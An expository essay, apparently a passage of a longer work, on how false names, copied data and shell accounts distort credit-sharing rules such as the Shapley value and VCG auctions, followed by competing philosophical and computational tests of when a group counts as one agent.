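None of this helps if people can copy the basic agents. In Burnat and Davidson's simulated data market, eight sellers had 60 examples each, and one of the payment rules paid the same amount for every example. Under that rule, a seller who split their examples among three accounts gained nothing, but one who also duplicated the examples raised their total payment by 77 percent.

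Replacing equal pay with the Shapley value doesn't solve the problem, because a copy and its original are interchangeable. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) notes that the symmetry axiom then requires them to have equal values, so someone who copies another owner's best examples can take part of that owner's credit. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before calculating the sum, but they consider it an open problem to protect against both copying in general and shell companies at once.

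## How can false names be kept off the list?

A fixed list removes the incentive to merge or split only if each agent appears on it once. But whoever keeps the list usually sees only *identities*, such as email addresses, accounts and company names, and one agent may control several. A *false name* is an identity that an agent adds to pass as more than one agent. If the ice cream shop took orders online, orders under the names Charlie, Marcie and Pattie could come from three children or from one child with three accounts.

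### Telling two accounts apart

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studies this problem in networks of computers that store files or check calculations for one another. These networks give the same job to several computers so that one faulty machine can't do much harm. The precaution fails if one machine poses as all of them, which Douceur calls a *Sybil attack*.

Unless a trusted authority vouches for two identities, the only direct way to show that they belong to different machines is to give them a task that one machine couldn't do alone. For example, a tester could send each identity a puzzle that takes a lot of trial and error to solve but almost no time to check, and set a tight deadline. To pass as two, a machine would have to solve two puzzles in the time allowed for one.

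This test measures computing power, though, which varies between machines. If the deadline is long enough for the slowest honest machine, a machine eight times as fast can pass as eight. The tester also has to test every identity at the same time. Otherwise, one machine could solve the puzzles one after another and register any number of names.

The tester could instead accept any identity that, say, ten accepted identities vouch for. But then ten dishonest machines, or one machine that has already passed as ten, can vouch for as many false names as they like. If the honest machines run their tests at different times, even the slowest machine can show a different name to each group of ten testers. In a network with 1,000 honest machines, it could get 100 names accepted.

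Douceur concludes that a network without an authority can keep false names out only under three conditions. All machines must have nearly equal resources, the whole network must test all identities at once, and a new identity must need more vouchers than there are faulty machines. He considers this unrealistic for a large network. Many networks that seem to have no authority rely on one indirectly, for instance when they identify machines by internet addresses that some organization hands out.

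An authority also needs a way to tell agents apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur doesn't provide one, and that in practice somebody has to check people manually or in person, which can be expensive in a large system. Such checks are easier for a company that signs contracts with twenty data suppliers than for a website that anyone can join.

### False names in an auction

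A designer who can't identify agents can look for a rule under which nobody gains by using false names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, look for such a rule in auctions of several goods. They start with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which gives the goods to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner for what the other bidders lose because that winner takes part. If everyone uses one name, nobody can gain by misstating what the goods are worth to them.

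Suppose two neighboring plots of land are for sale. Ann values each plot at 7, so both are worth 14 to her. Bob values the pair at 12 but has no use for a single plot. Ann wins both and pays 12, because Bob would have won them if she hadn't bid.

Now Ann enters under two names, each bidding 7 for a different plot, and both win. Without the first name, Bob would get the land and the other bidders' total value would be 12. With the first name in the auction, their total value is 7, from the second name's plot. The first name pays the difference, 5. The second name also pays 5, so Ann pays 10 instead of 12.

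She can do even better by exaggerating. If each name bids 12, the other bidders' winning bids total 12 whether or not that name takes part, so neither name pays anything. Even someone who valued each plot at 1 could take both from Bob for free.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara prove that if an auction always gives the goods to those who value them most, bidders can sometimes gain by lying about their names or their valuations. To see why, suppose that Ann wants only the first of the same plots, Carol wants only the second, and each values hers at 7. Their combined 14 exceeds Bob's 12, so they should both win. Ann would still win if she valued her plot at anything above 5, so the auction can't charge her more than 5 without giving her a reason to understate her value. The same goes for Carol.

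A bidder who values each plot at 7 could pose as both Ann and Carol and pay at most 10 in total. To make this pointless, the auction must charge that bidder at most 10 for both plots under one name. But then someone who values each plot at 5.50 could claim to value each at 7 and get both for at most 10. That bidder should lose to Bob, because their total value of 11 is less than his 12.

The VCG auction is safe from false names if a new bidder never adds more to the total value when more bidders are already present. This condition holds, for example, when the goods are identical and nobody values an extra unit more than the one before. It fails for the two plots, where Ann's first name adds nothing to the 12 that Bob would get from the land, but her second name then raises the total to 14.

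### Paying for skills

In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005) study joint projects rather than auctions. They assume the designer has a list of all the skills and resources anyone might bring and knows what each combination can produce, but doesn't know who has what. Agents can hide a skill, but they can't claim one they lack, because the work would expose them. If the designer credits each skill separately and pays agents the sum for their skills, using false names or merging doesn't change their total pay, as with any fixed list. But agents may still gain by hiding skills.

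Suppose a truck can deliver a load worth 1 with either of two trailers. Ann owns the truck and Bob owns both trailers. Under the Shapley value, the truck gets 2/3 and each trailer gets 1/6, so Bob gets 1/3. If he hides one trailer, the other becomes as necessary as the truck, and he gets 1/2.

Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, propose a rule that prevents this. It calculates the Shapley value of every skill on the full list $T$ once. When agents declare a set of skills $S$, it divides what those skills produce in proportion to these values:

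$$\pi_s(S)=v(S)\,\frac{\mathrm{Sh}_s(T)}{\sum_{t\in S}\mathrm{Sh}_t(T)}.$$

Bob still gets 1/3 if he declares both trailers, but if he hides one, he gets 1/6 divided by (2/3 + 1/6), which is 1/5. In general, hiding a skill can't raise an agent's share of the total, and it can't raise the total either, as long as extra skills never do harm.

A rule that protects against false names in this way can treat honest people unequally. Suppose Bob really has only one trailer and nobody has the other. Ann and Bob are equally indispensable, but she gets 4/5 and he gets 1/5. The designer can't distinguish Bob from someone who is hiding a second trailer, so Bob gets the same payment as that person would.

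The rule may also pay for a skill that contributes nothing to the project at hand. Ohta and colleagues prove that any rule must sometimes do this if it pays out the whole total and makes hiding skills unprofitable. Suppose skills A and B can earn a dollar together, as can C and D, but all four together still earn only one dollar. If someone with A, B and C hides C, then D is useless, and a rule that pays nothing for useless skills would give A and B the whole dollar. To discourage hiding, the rule would therefore have to pay that person the whole dollar when all four skills are declared, leaving nothing for D. The same argument applies to any other three skills, so every skill would have to get nothing, even though the rule must pay out the whole dollar.

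In random games with 3 to 12 skills, the new rule allocated on average only about a tenth of the total differently from the ordinary Shapley value. Dütting, Henzinger and Weber (2018), in *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically*, suggest using the new rule to pay people who recommend a product, because they might otherwise hold back some of their arguments for buying it.

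The rule requires a complete list of skills and assumes that no skill can be declared under more than one name. Training data don't fit this assumption, because anyone can copy a file and submit it again under another name.

### Treating copies as one player

The raw Banzhaf value offers some protection against copying. According to *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020), a seller's total doesn't change when they submit a copy under a second name, if the copy adds nothing to the original and data have diminishing returns. In the earlier example of two sellers with the same file, a seller who adds a copy still gets 1/2 in total, because each of the three names gets 1/4. But rescaling the values to pay out the whole prize would raise that seller's share to 2/3, the same as under the Shapley value.

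Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and also be immune to false names. This follows from the earlier example in which one of two required sellers splits into two names and raises her share from 1/2 to 2/3. In their paper on skills, Yokoo and colleagues had already used the same example to rule out any rule that pays out the whole total and treats interchangeable identities equally. Paying by some other formula therefore isn't enough, unless it gives up one of those two properties. Burnat and Davidson instead change what counts as a player:

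1. Compare the submitted items and link any two that appear to be the same. The evidence could be identical files, a high similarity score or a record of a common source.
2. Group all items that are connected by links, directly or through other items, into a cluster. Each cluster is one player, whoever submitted the items.
3. Replace each cluster by a representative, for example by keeping one copy of each duplicate. Otherwise, a photo that someone submits ten times could have ten times the influence on the model.
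4. Train models on different combinations of clusters and calculate each cluster's Shapley or Banzhaf value.
5. Divide each cluster's credit among the names that submitted its items.

They call the result a *quotient semivalue*. In mathematics, forming a quotient means treating equivalent things as one, and semivalues are a family of rules that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

Under this method, a manipulation can't change an owner's total payment at all if it meets two conditions. First, it must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, so that each cluster earns the same amount. This requires every copy to end up in the same cluster as its original. Second, the owner's combined share of each cluster must stay the same however many names they use, so that they receive the same portion of what the cluster earns.

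Giving each name an equal share would violate the second condition. If Ann and Bob independently submit the same photo, each gets half of its credit. If Ann submits it again under another name, she gets two thirds. To prevent this, the designer needs to know that both names are hers, but two accounts with identical photos look the same whether one person or two people control them.

### How well it works

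Burnat and Davidson tested the method in the simulated data market described earlier, which had eight sellers. The sellers' examples trained a model to sort items into four classes, and a set of examples was valued by how much accuracy it added. One seller tried to earn more by using several names. The table shows that seller's total payment as a multiple of the honest payment, averaged over 50 runs.

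| What the seller does | Shapley value | Raw Banzhaf value | Quotient Shapley value, using similarity | Quotient Shapley value, knowing the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Submits slightly altered copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Splits the data among three names without copying | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

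With the quotient method, a seller who would have gained 74 percent by copying loses 4 percent instead. But the similarity check can't detect a seller who splits the data without copying any of it. If the seller puts a third of the examples in each of three accounts, no example appears twice, and the accounts look exactly like three small sellers. Detecting them takes other evidence, such as a shared bank account or license.

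But a clean split doesn't have to be profitable. In these experiments, the players were accounts or groups of linked accounts, so an undetected account became an extra player. If each player were instead a single example together with its copies, the designer could pay each owner the sum of the credits for their examples, as Lee and colleagues do. Dividing the examples among accounts would then make no difference. Burnat and Davidson suggest this combination of clustering copies and summing credits. It would take much more computation, because there could be almost as many players as examples, and the designer would still need a way to divide the credit for clusters that have several owners.

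They also tested the method on photos and news articles, with four sellers who had 50 examples each. Under the ordinary Shapley value, submitting slightly altered copies raised a seller's payment by 7 percent for photos and 72 percent for articles. The quotient method removed both gains when it was given the true owners. When it relied on similarity instead, the result depended on the similarity threshold for linking two items. For photos, thresholds of 0.90 and above worked. For articles, thresholds of 0.90 and below worked, but at 0.95 the seller gained 78 percent.

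The difference comes from the length of the vectors that software used to represent the photos and articles. The experiment made copies by adding random noise of the same size to each vector. The photo vectors were about 28 times as long as the article vectors, so the noise hardly affected them, and most photo copies had a similarity of at least 0.9998 to the original. Many article copies had a similarity of only about 0.92, so a threshold of 0.95 missed them. A real seller might reword an article instead, which could change its vector by more or less than this noise did.

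Burnat and Davidson propose simulating the market beforehand to find a safe range of thresholds. For another set of photos, they predicted that the range would start at 0.78. When they tested this, the seller gained 70 percent by copying at a threshold of 0.75 and nothing at 0.80 or above. However, copying was also unprofitable under the ordinary Shapley value in that test, so the prediction helped to avoid a harmful threshold but didn't stop an attack that would otherwise have worked.

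### Missed links and false links

A low threshold can create a new way to profit from false names, because it may link unrelated sellers. Suppose Ann's data and Bob's data each earn 100 dollars, and Ann uses three names. If the method links her three names only to each other, she still gets 100 dollars. If it also links them to Bob by mistake, the cluster might earn 200 dollars, and splitting that equally among the four names would give Ann 150 dollars and Bob 50.

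Mistakes can also spread. If a few of Ann's items resemble Bob's and a few of Bob's resemble Carol's, all three end up in one cluster, even if none of Ann's items resemble Carol's.

Burnat and Davidson compared the two kinds of error by starting from the true owners, then removing some of the correct links and adding some false ones. The seller again submitted altered copies under extra names, and each name in a cluster got an equal share. The table shows the seller's payment as a multiple of what it would have received by acting honestly.

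| Correct links missed | No false links | False links for 10% of unrelated pairs | For 20% | For 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.46 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.47 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| 40% | 1.13 | 1.59 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Without any defense, the multiple was 1.71, so a method that falsely links a fifth of unrelated pairs is worse than using no defense. Missed links do less damage because names can stay connected through other links. If all three of Ann's names are linked to each other, any one of those links can be missed without splitting the cluster.

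Dividing a cluster's credit by the number of original items, instead of the number of names, makes false links less harmful. In separate runs where 20 percent of unrelated pairs were falsely linked, it reduced the multiple from 1.80 to 1.38. This worked because the simulation recorded who owned each original, and a real market might not have that record.

Lowering the threshold to catch clean splits is also a mistake. In the simulated market, a threshold of 0.85 raised a clean split's payoff from 1.60 to 1.84 times the honest payment. The lower threshold linked some of the false names to honest sellers, and the false names then collected part of those sellers' credit.

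### Charging for names

A fee can discourage false names even when nobody can detect them. Creating an extra name usually has some cost, but a finite one. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, point out that most theories of how to design rules implicitly treat this cost as infinite, while most work on false names treats it as zero.

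Suppose a project needs all $n$ agents, and one of them already has $k$ names, all of which the project also needs. Under the Shapley value, another required name raises that agent's share of the prize by

$$\frac{k+1}{n+k}-\frac{k}{n+k-1}=\frac{n-1}{(n+k-1)(n+k)}.$$

Each extra name splits the prize into more shares and so adds less than the one before, which means any fixed fee eventually exceeds the gain. In the earlier example, with a prize of 600 dollars and a fee of 40 dollars per extra name, one of two required sellers stopped at three names. With five required sellers, each starts with 120 dollars. If one of them adds names, the second brings in another 80 dollars, the third about 57, the fourth about 43 and the fifth about 33. That seller therefore stops at four names, collects 300 dollars and keeps 180 after fees. Each of the other sellers falls from 120 dollars to 75.

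The fee limits the splitting but doesn't prevent it. It would have to be at least 80 dollars to make even a second name unprofitable. Everyone would have to pay it for their first name too, since the designer can't tell which names are extra. An honest seller would keep only 40 of the 120 dollars. With two or three sellers, the fee would have to be 100 dollars. A designer who didn't know how many sellers were required could charge everyone 100 dollars, but with more than six sellers, honest ones would pay more than they earned.

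Small fees also did little good in the earlier contest for a fixed pot, in which six people each bought ten names and kept 20 dollars. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna suggest shrinking the pot as more names register, an idea they call "pie shrinking with crowding". If names are free, a person must never earn more with two names than with one, so each additional name has to cut the payment per name at least in half. A pot that pays 720 dollars to a single entrant can then pay at most 360 dollars each to two, 180 each to three and 22.50 each to six. Six honest people would get only 135 of the 720 dollars, which leaves each of them with hardly more than the 20 dollars they kept in the contest.

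Checking identities may waste less money, but it can drive people away. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, note that organizations that want as many users as possible avoid burdensome checks. Conitzer and Yokoo consider it most promising to combine identity checks with rules that make false names less profitable. Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposes checking only some groups of names, chosen according to what they reported, and discarding some of the reports if one agent is found to be behind several of them. In the land auction, the seller could check just the two winning names, since Ann saves money only if both win.

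## What makes a group one agent?

Identity checks can stop one child from ordering ice cream under three names, but they don't settle whether Marcie and Pattie should count as one customer if they live together and share their money. Anyone who draws up a fixed list of agents has to answer that question first. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several tests for when a group is a single agent. To be useful for assigning credit, a test should produce one list instead of several overlapping ones, and agents shouldn't be able to change how many agents they count as whenever that benefits them. The tests disagree even about ordinary cases, such as a firm, a married couple, a program running in several identical copies, and a person who wants both to lose weight and to eat cake.

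### Predicting a group as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. Under the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics. Under the *design stance*, we assume it will work as its designer intended. Under the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares a falling stone with a program that plays the board game Go. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a curve, so the physical stance works better. The program contains a huge list of numbers that nobody could use to predict its moves by hand, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful description.

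Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* applies the intentional stance to *superagents*, which are groups, such as corporations and states, whose members are agents too. A group qualifies if it helps to think of the group itself, and not only its members, as an agent. In a dialogue with the AI model Claude, which supplied several of the examples, Kulveit agrees that a corporation usually qualifies, because one can often predict its behavior from its goals and its beliefs about the market. A crowd in a shopping mall doesn't, because its members have no common plan. A group can qualify without being powerful. Kulveit's example of a weak superagent is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency of its own but much less than the students who belong to it.

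A corporation, its departments and its employees can all pass this test, so it doesn't produce a single list of agents. A firm with 5 departments and 100 employees could count as 1, 5 or 100 agents, or as 106 if the list includes both groups and their members. Kulveit says he doesn't yet have a satisfactory account of what makes a superagent real. He wants a mathematical theory that describes agents at every level in the same way, which would help explain how the levels interact but not which level to count.

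The answer also depends on who is predicting. An investor who sees only quarterly reports may do best by treating a firm as one agent, while a manager who knows that its sales and engineering divisions are feuding will do better by treating it as two. Agents can also influence the answer with little effort. Two firms that announce a joint strategy and stick to it become easier to predict as one agent, and a firm that wants to be counted as two can let its divisions announce conflicting plans.

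### Views that the members don't hold

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents because they hold views that one can't read off from their members' views on the same question. Suppose three partners are deciding whether to open a second shop. They agree that they should open it only if there is enough demand and they can afford the rent. Their opinions follow a pattern from List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes*:

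| | Enough demand? | Affordable rent? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each partner is consistent, but by majority vote the partners accept both conditions for opening the shop and still reject opening it. This wouldn't matter in an opinion poll, because respondents don't have to act together. But the partners have to sign the lease or turn it down, and they may have to explain their decision to a bank.

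They could avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the two conditions and accepting whatever follows. The firm then decides to open the shop, although only Ann thinks it should. Now suppose Bob changes his mind about demand but still opposes the shop. A majority now believes there is too little demand, so the firm drops the plan. The firm's view about the shop has changed, although no partner's has. The firm's view still depends on what the partners think, but working it out requires knowing their opinions on all the linked questions.

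List uses the term *corporate attitudes* for views that a group holds as an agent in its own right. He contrasts them with *aggregate attitudes*, which only summarize what individuals think, and *common attitudes*, which all members hold and know they share. Only corporate attitudes imply that the group is an agent. Consistency isn't enough to make a group an agent, as betting markets show. If a bet on a candidate's victory and a bet on the same candidate's defeat together cost 95 cents, and one of them must pay a dollar, traders can buy both and make a sure profit. Such trades push the prices toward consistency, but List regards this as a by-product of the traders' incentives.

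The argument from voting assumes that members vote sincerely. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* discusses a court that must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant's confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore want a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground, so a vote on the grounds leads to no retrial. The first judge could prevent this by pretending to believe that the confession was forced. That ground would then have two votes, and the defendant would get a retrial. The court's apparent reasoning would be the result of one judge's tactics. Even so, the court would officially hold that the confession was forced, which only one judge believes.

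*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the idea on legal precedents. If a court has a mind of its own, premises that it states but most of its judges reject should carry as much weight in later cases as premises that most of them accept. The study did not find that the court's attitudes diverge from its members' in this way. That weakens the argument that courts have minds of their own, though a firm might follow its official premises more closely, because managers can order employees to act on them.

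The argument shows at most that the firm is an agent. It doesn't show that the partners have stopped being agents, so it doesn't settle whether the list of agents to credit should contain the firm, the three partners or all four. A group can also change its status easily, because any three people can adopt the procedure in an afternoon and drop it the next day, though following it is hard when most of them dislike the result.

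### One utility function

A stricter test, from economics, would count a group as a single agent if its joint choices are those of an *expected-utility maximizer*. Such an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always picks the option with the highest average utility. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utility of a group that passes this test must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

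The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Coalitional agency*, doubts that this is how sensible agents would merge. He later illustrated the problem with Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Suppose they have 12 cakes, Alice gets $x$ of them, and the merged agent maximizes

$$a\,x+b\,(12-x).$$

The merged agent gives all 12 cakes to Alice if $a$ is larger than $b$, and to Bob if $b$ is larger. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cakes, so a tiny incentive could lead it to give them all to one person. No weights make it prefer six each. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide who gets everything, but an expected-utility maximizer never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also have a strong reason to back out.

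One reply is that rational bargainers won't accept a deal if another would be better for both, so they will choose one that is Pareto optimal. If they can randomize, every such deal maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. They may first have to toss a coin to choose between equally good deals, but then they can act as a single maximizer. Often they don't need the coin toss. For example, if each valued cake by the square root of the amount, equal weights would give them six cakes each without a toss.

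Even Alice and Bob as Ngo describes them could gain by accepting all-or-nothing results. Suppose they pool 12 bags of flour a day, and a fair coin flip decides each day whose cakes take one bag each and whose take two. If they always split the flour equally, each gets six cakes on one-bag days and three on two-bag days, or 4.5 on average. A merged agent with equal weights would instead give all the flour to whoever needs less per cake that day, so each would get 12 cakes or none, which averages 6.

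Ngo replies that such deals fail under slightly less ideal conditions. Each person has a reason to lie about the costs. On a bad day, the loser could take back six bags of flour and make three cakes instead of getting none. Outsiders can also exploit the deal. A friend of Alice's could sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, so Bob's money would help feed Alice. Ngo thinks these problems show that the model lacks a way to protect each member's interests after the merger, though economists might treat them as practical difficulties. His objection is strongest for a single large decision, because if the flour arrives every day, someone who loses today has a reason to stay in the deal for tomorrow.

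If the test is used to list agents, it counts some strangers as one agent. For example, two people who have never met but whose only goal is to save the same park act as though they had one utility function. The test is also easy to fail on purpose. A firm that wanted to count as several agents could insist on making one trivial decision by lot.

### Coalitional agency

Ngo's alternative is to think of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that have agreed on a decision procedure rather than a utility function. The procedure should be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. For example, when Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece, Alice can protect herself by cutting two pieces she likes equally, without having to trust Bob or know his tastes.

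For more complicated agents, Ngo suggests combining several procedures. The members would bet against each other on what will happen, and the market's prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs. Members would bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward, so nobody would gain by bidding more than they expected the plan to earn. They would choose goals by voting, perhaps by drawing one ballot at random and adopting whatever is on it. He conjectures that expected-utility maximizers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this. If so, one could still say that the coalition has beliefs and goals, even though it doesn't maximize a weighted sum.

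The lottery makes honest voting the best choice for each person acting alone, but compromises still depend on trust or enforcement. Suppose Alice and Bob each value their own favorite goal at 1, the other's favorite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for their favorites, each gets 0.5 on average. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7. But if Bob votes for the compromise as promised, Alice can get 0.85 on average by voting for her favorite.

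Ngo applies the idea to people, companies and countries. He describes himself as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves, and the United States as a coalition of states. He also treats a person's goals as coalition members that try to protect themselves, though he concedes that this is less plausible for smaller and simpler goals. The theory is meant to work at every scale, so it doesn't specify a lowest level at which to start counting agents. When discussing whether individuals are more basic than coalitions, he argued that anyone who talks about individual rationality has already decided which coalitions count as individuals. Alice and Bob can form a coalition by agreeing on who cuts and who chooses, and dissolve it after they have eaten.

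### Calculating whether something is an agent

Computer scientists have tried to replace these judgments with calculations. Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behavior. A *device* reacts to each situation by a fixed rule, such as "turn right at a wall". An *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed actions if the system is some device, averaged over many possible devices, and let $M_g$ be the same for agents. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

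$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated maze with four balloons, any of which could be an agent's goal. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. If agents could have only one goal, the device explanation fitted far better. If they could occasionally change their goal, the agent explanation fitted better, by an even larger margin. Whether something looks like an agent can therefore depend on whether the observer's model allows for changes of goal. The method also assumes that someone has already picked out the system to test. It can show that one triangle is probably an agent, but if two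 triangles and the pair they form all pass, it doesn't determine whether to count one, two or three agents.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) goes further and proposes a method that produces a list of agents. It defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

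Their simplest example is a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent, so going right finds it 70 percent of the time and going left 30 percent. A mouse that learned about the change would go left if someone usually put the cheese on the left instead, or if the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

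To apply the method, an experimenter changes how one part of the system works, keeps the other parts fixed and records what responds. The experimenter then cuts some of the connections. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to an end. But the mouse responds to changes in where the cheese is even though getting the cheese has no further effects, so the cheese is a goal. Decisions that connect to a common goal, directly or through other decisions and goals, count as one agent's.

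This last step can merge agents that one would want to keep separate. If a person and a robot share a goal, the method lists them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and hope to fix it, perhaps by accounting for what each decision-maker remembers. The method can also list one person as two agents, such as someone whose choice of lunch affects only their enjoyment and whose choice of pension affects only their income. This happens because the method assumes that an agent's goals connect all its decisions. It needs that assumption because no experiment of this kind could show whether unrelated decisions come from one agent or two.

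The list also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning program in which a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* picks the action with the highest prediction. If the experimenter includes the critic's predictions and their accuracy, the method finds two agents, one that tries to predict accurately and one that tries to get high predictions. If the experimenter includes only actions, their results and the reward, it finds one agent that tries to get the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

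A contract can change how many agents this method counts. If Marcie and Pattie agree to share all their ice cream equally, each responds to the same total, and the method counts them as one agent. If they agree on separate portions and each cares only about her own, it counts them as two.

### When a country behaves like a citizen

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain why the simpler description of the learning program is legitimate. A model that treats a group as a single agent is a valid *abstraction* of a model that describes each member if changes in the detailed model can be translated into changes in the simpler one, and both then predict the same results. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model of the actor and critic as a single agent pursuing the reward passes this test. They worry that simple AI systems could likewise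 form a collective agent by accident, with goals that none of them has individually.

They distinguish *non-trivial* agents, whose behavior also changes with circumstances, because anything can count as maximizing a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. With such a function, no action is better than any other.

To measure collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, perhaps because it comes from useful factories, but suffer from the world total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tested how well they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. For comparison, they predicted that pollution would stay at its original level, or at its original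 average if the voting rule involved chance.

| | Random dictator | Median | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error when predicting no change | 4.645 | 1.248 | 1.254 |
| Error when treating countries as agents | 5.077 | 0.142 | 0.062 |
| Reduction in error | −9.3% | 88.6% | 95.0% |

The VCG rule, introduced earlier as an auction, picks the option with the highest total value, summed over everyone. In this model, the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as a single citizen's, so a country that uses the rule behaves like one very large citizen. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen chosen by lot decides for the country, and the outcome depends heavily on who is chosen.

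The same citizens can therefore make up a country that looks like an agent under one constitution and not under another. But countries with random dictators may still be agents despite their poor result, because Jørgensen and colleagues tested only one form of utility function and trained a neural network to translate citizens' preferences into a country's. A different function or a better translation might have predicted more. The simulation provides little evidence about real countries, since its main purpose was to show that the method can work.

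### Four cases

| Test | Firm | Married couple | Copies of a program | Person with conflicting drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | One, but so is each employee | One or two, depending on the decision | One or many, depending on their tasks | One |
| Views that members don't hold | One, if it has a procedure for reaching them | One, if they have a procedure | Many, if they always agree | Applies only if drives have views |
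| One utility function | One, if its choices are consistent | One, if they keep to fixed weights | One, if they have the same goal | Often not one |
| Coalitional agency | One, made of many | One, made of two, if they keep to a procedure | One, made of many, if they keep to a procedure | One, made of several |
| Kenton and colleagues' method | One, if everyone works for the same goal | One, if they share a goal | One, if they share a goal | Several, if the drives are unrelated |

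A firm looks most like a single agent from the outside. Kenton and colleagues use a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit as an example of an agent. But if the model also includes the bonuses of the sales manager and the head of engineering, each manager may respond to a different bonus, in which case the firm counts as at least two agents. An owner who wants more entries could get them by rewriting the managers' contracts, without changing what the firm makes or sells.

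A couple is too small for the majority problem, but it can still reach a decision that neither partner supports. Suppose a couple, a builder and an accountant, are thinking of buying a house. The builder thinks the house is sound but too expensive, and the accountant thinks they can afford it but that the roof will collapse, so both are against buying it. But if the builder decides whether the house is sound and the accountant decides whether they can afford it, they will buy it. By List and Pettit's reasoning, the view that they should buy the house is the couple's own. Yet the partners may have separate jobs and friends and vote for different parties, so for most purposes one would predict each partner's behavior separately.

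Identical copies of a program needn't form one agent. Suppose a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same program to negotiate a price. The copies have opposite goals, so they count as two agents under the utility test and Kenton and colleagues' method. If an operator instead tells ten copies to search for the same bug, they count as one. When all ten have the same information and reason alike, a majority vote among them can't produce a view that the individual copies don't hold, so List and Pettit's argument gives no reason to count an additional group agent.

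Copies are also the easiest of the four to manipulate. An operator can make more of them in seconds and change their goals with a new instruction. A rule that gives each copy a vote would reward copying, as a data market does if it pays separately for duplicates.

The strictest test, which requires a single consistent utility function, gives the oddest result for a person with conflicting drives. Someone who decides in the morning to skip dessert and orders it in the evening may fail it, but few people would conclude that this person deserves two votes, or none. The prediction test avoids this problem, because people who change their minds are still much easier to understand as agents than as mechanisms. Kulveit thinks it often makes sense to see a mind as a group of smaller agents. He contrasts people who suppress some of their desires, as in an "internal dictatorship", with people whose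 desires cooperate. If Kulveit is right, even a list of people leaves out the smaller agents within each person. But a craving for sugar may not be able to plan or keep a promise, and if it can't, there is little to gain from calling it an agent.

### Is there a right list?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nothing is an agent in an absolute sense. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behavior to pursue them. In their view, whether something meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes. The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick could be drawn at the hand or at the tip of the stick. What counts as the source of an action depends on which causes one includes, as with the actor and critic. A broken thermostat that always sets the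 room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal. A program that always answers the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing how it responds to a given input.

If this is right, there is no single correct list of agents, and a designer should choose one that suits the purpose. A tax office may count a couple as one household while the electoral register lists them as two voters, and neither is wrong. A software company might treat all copies of its program as one agent when fixing a fault and as many when calculating how much computing power they need.

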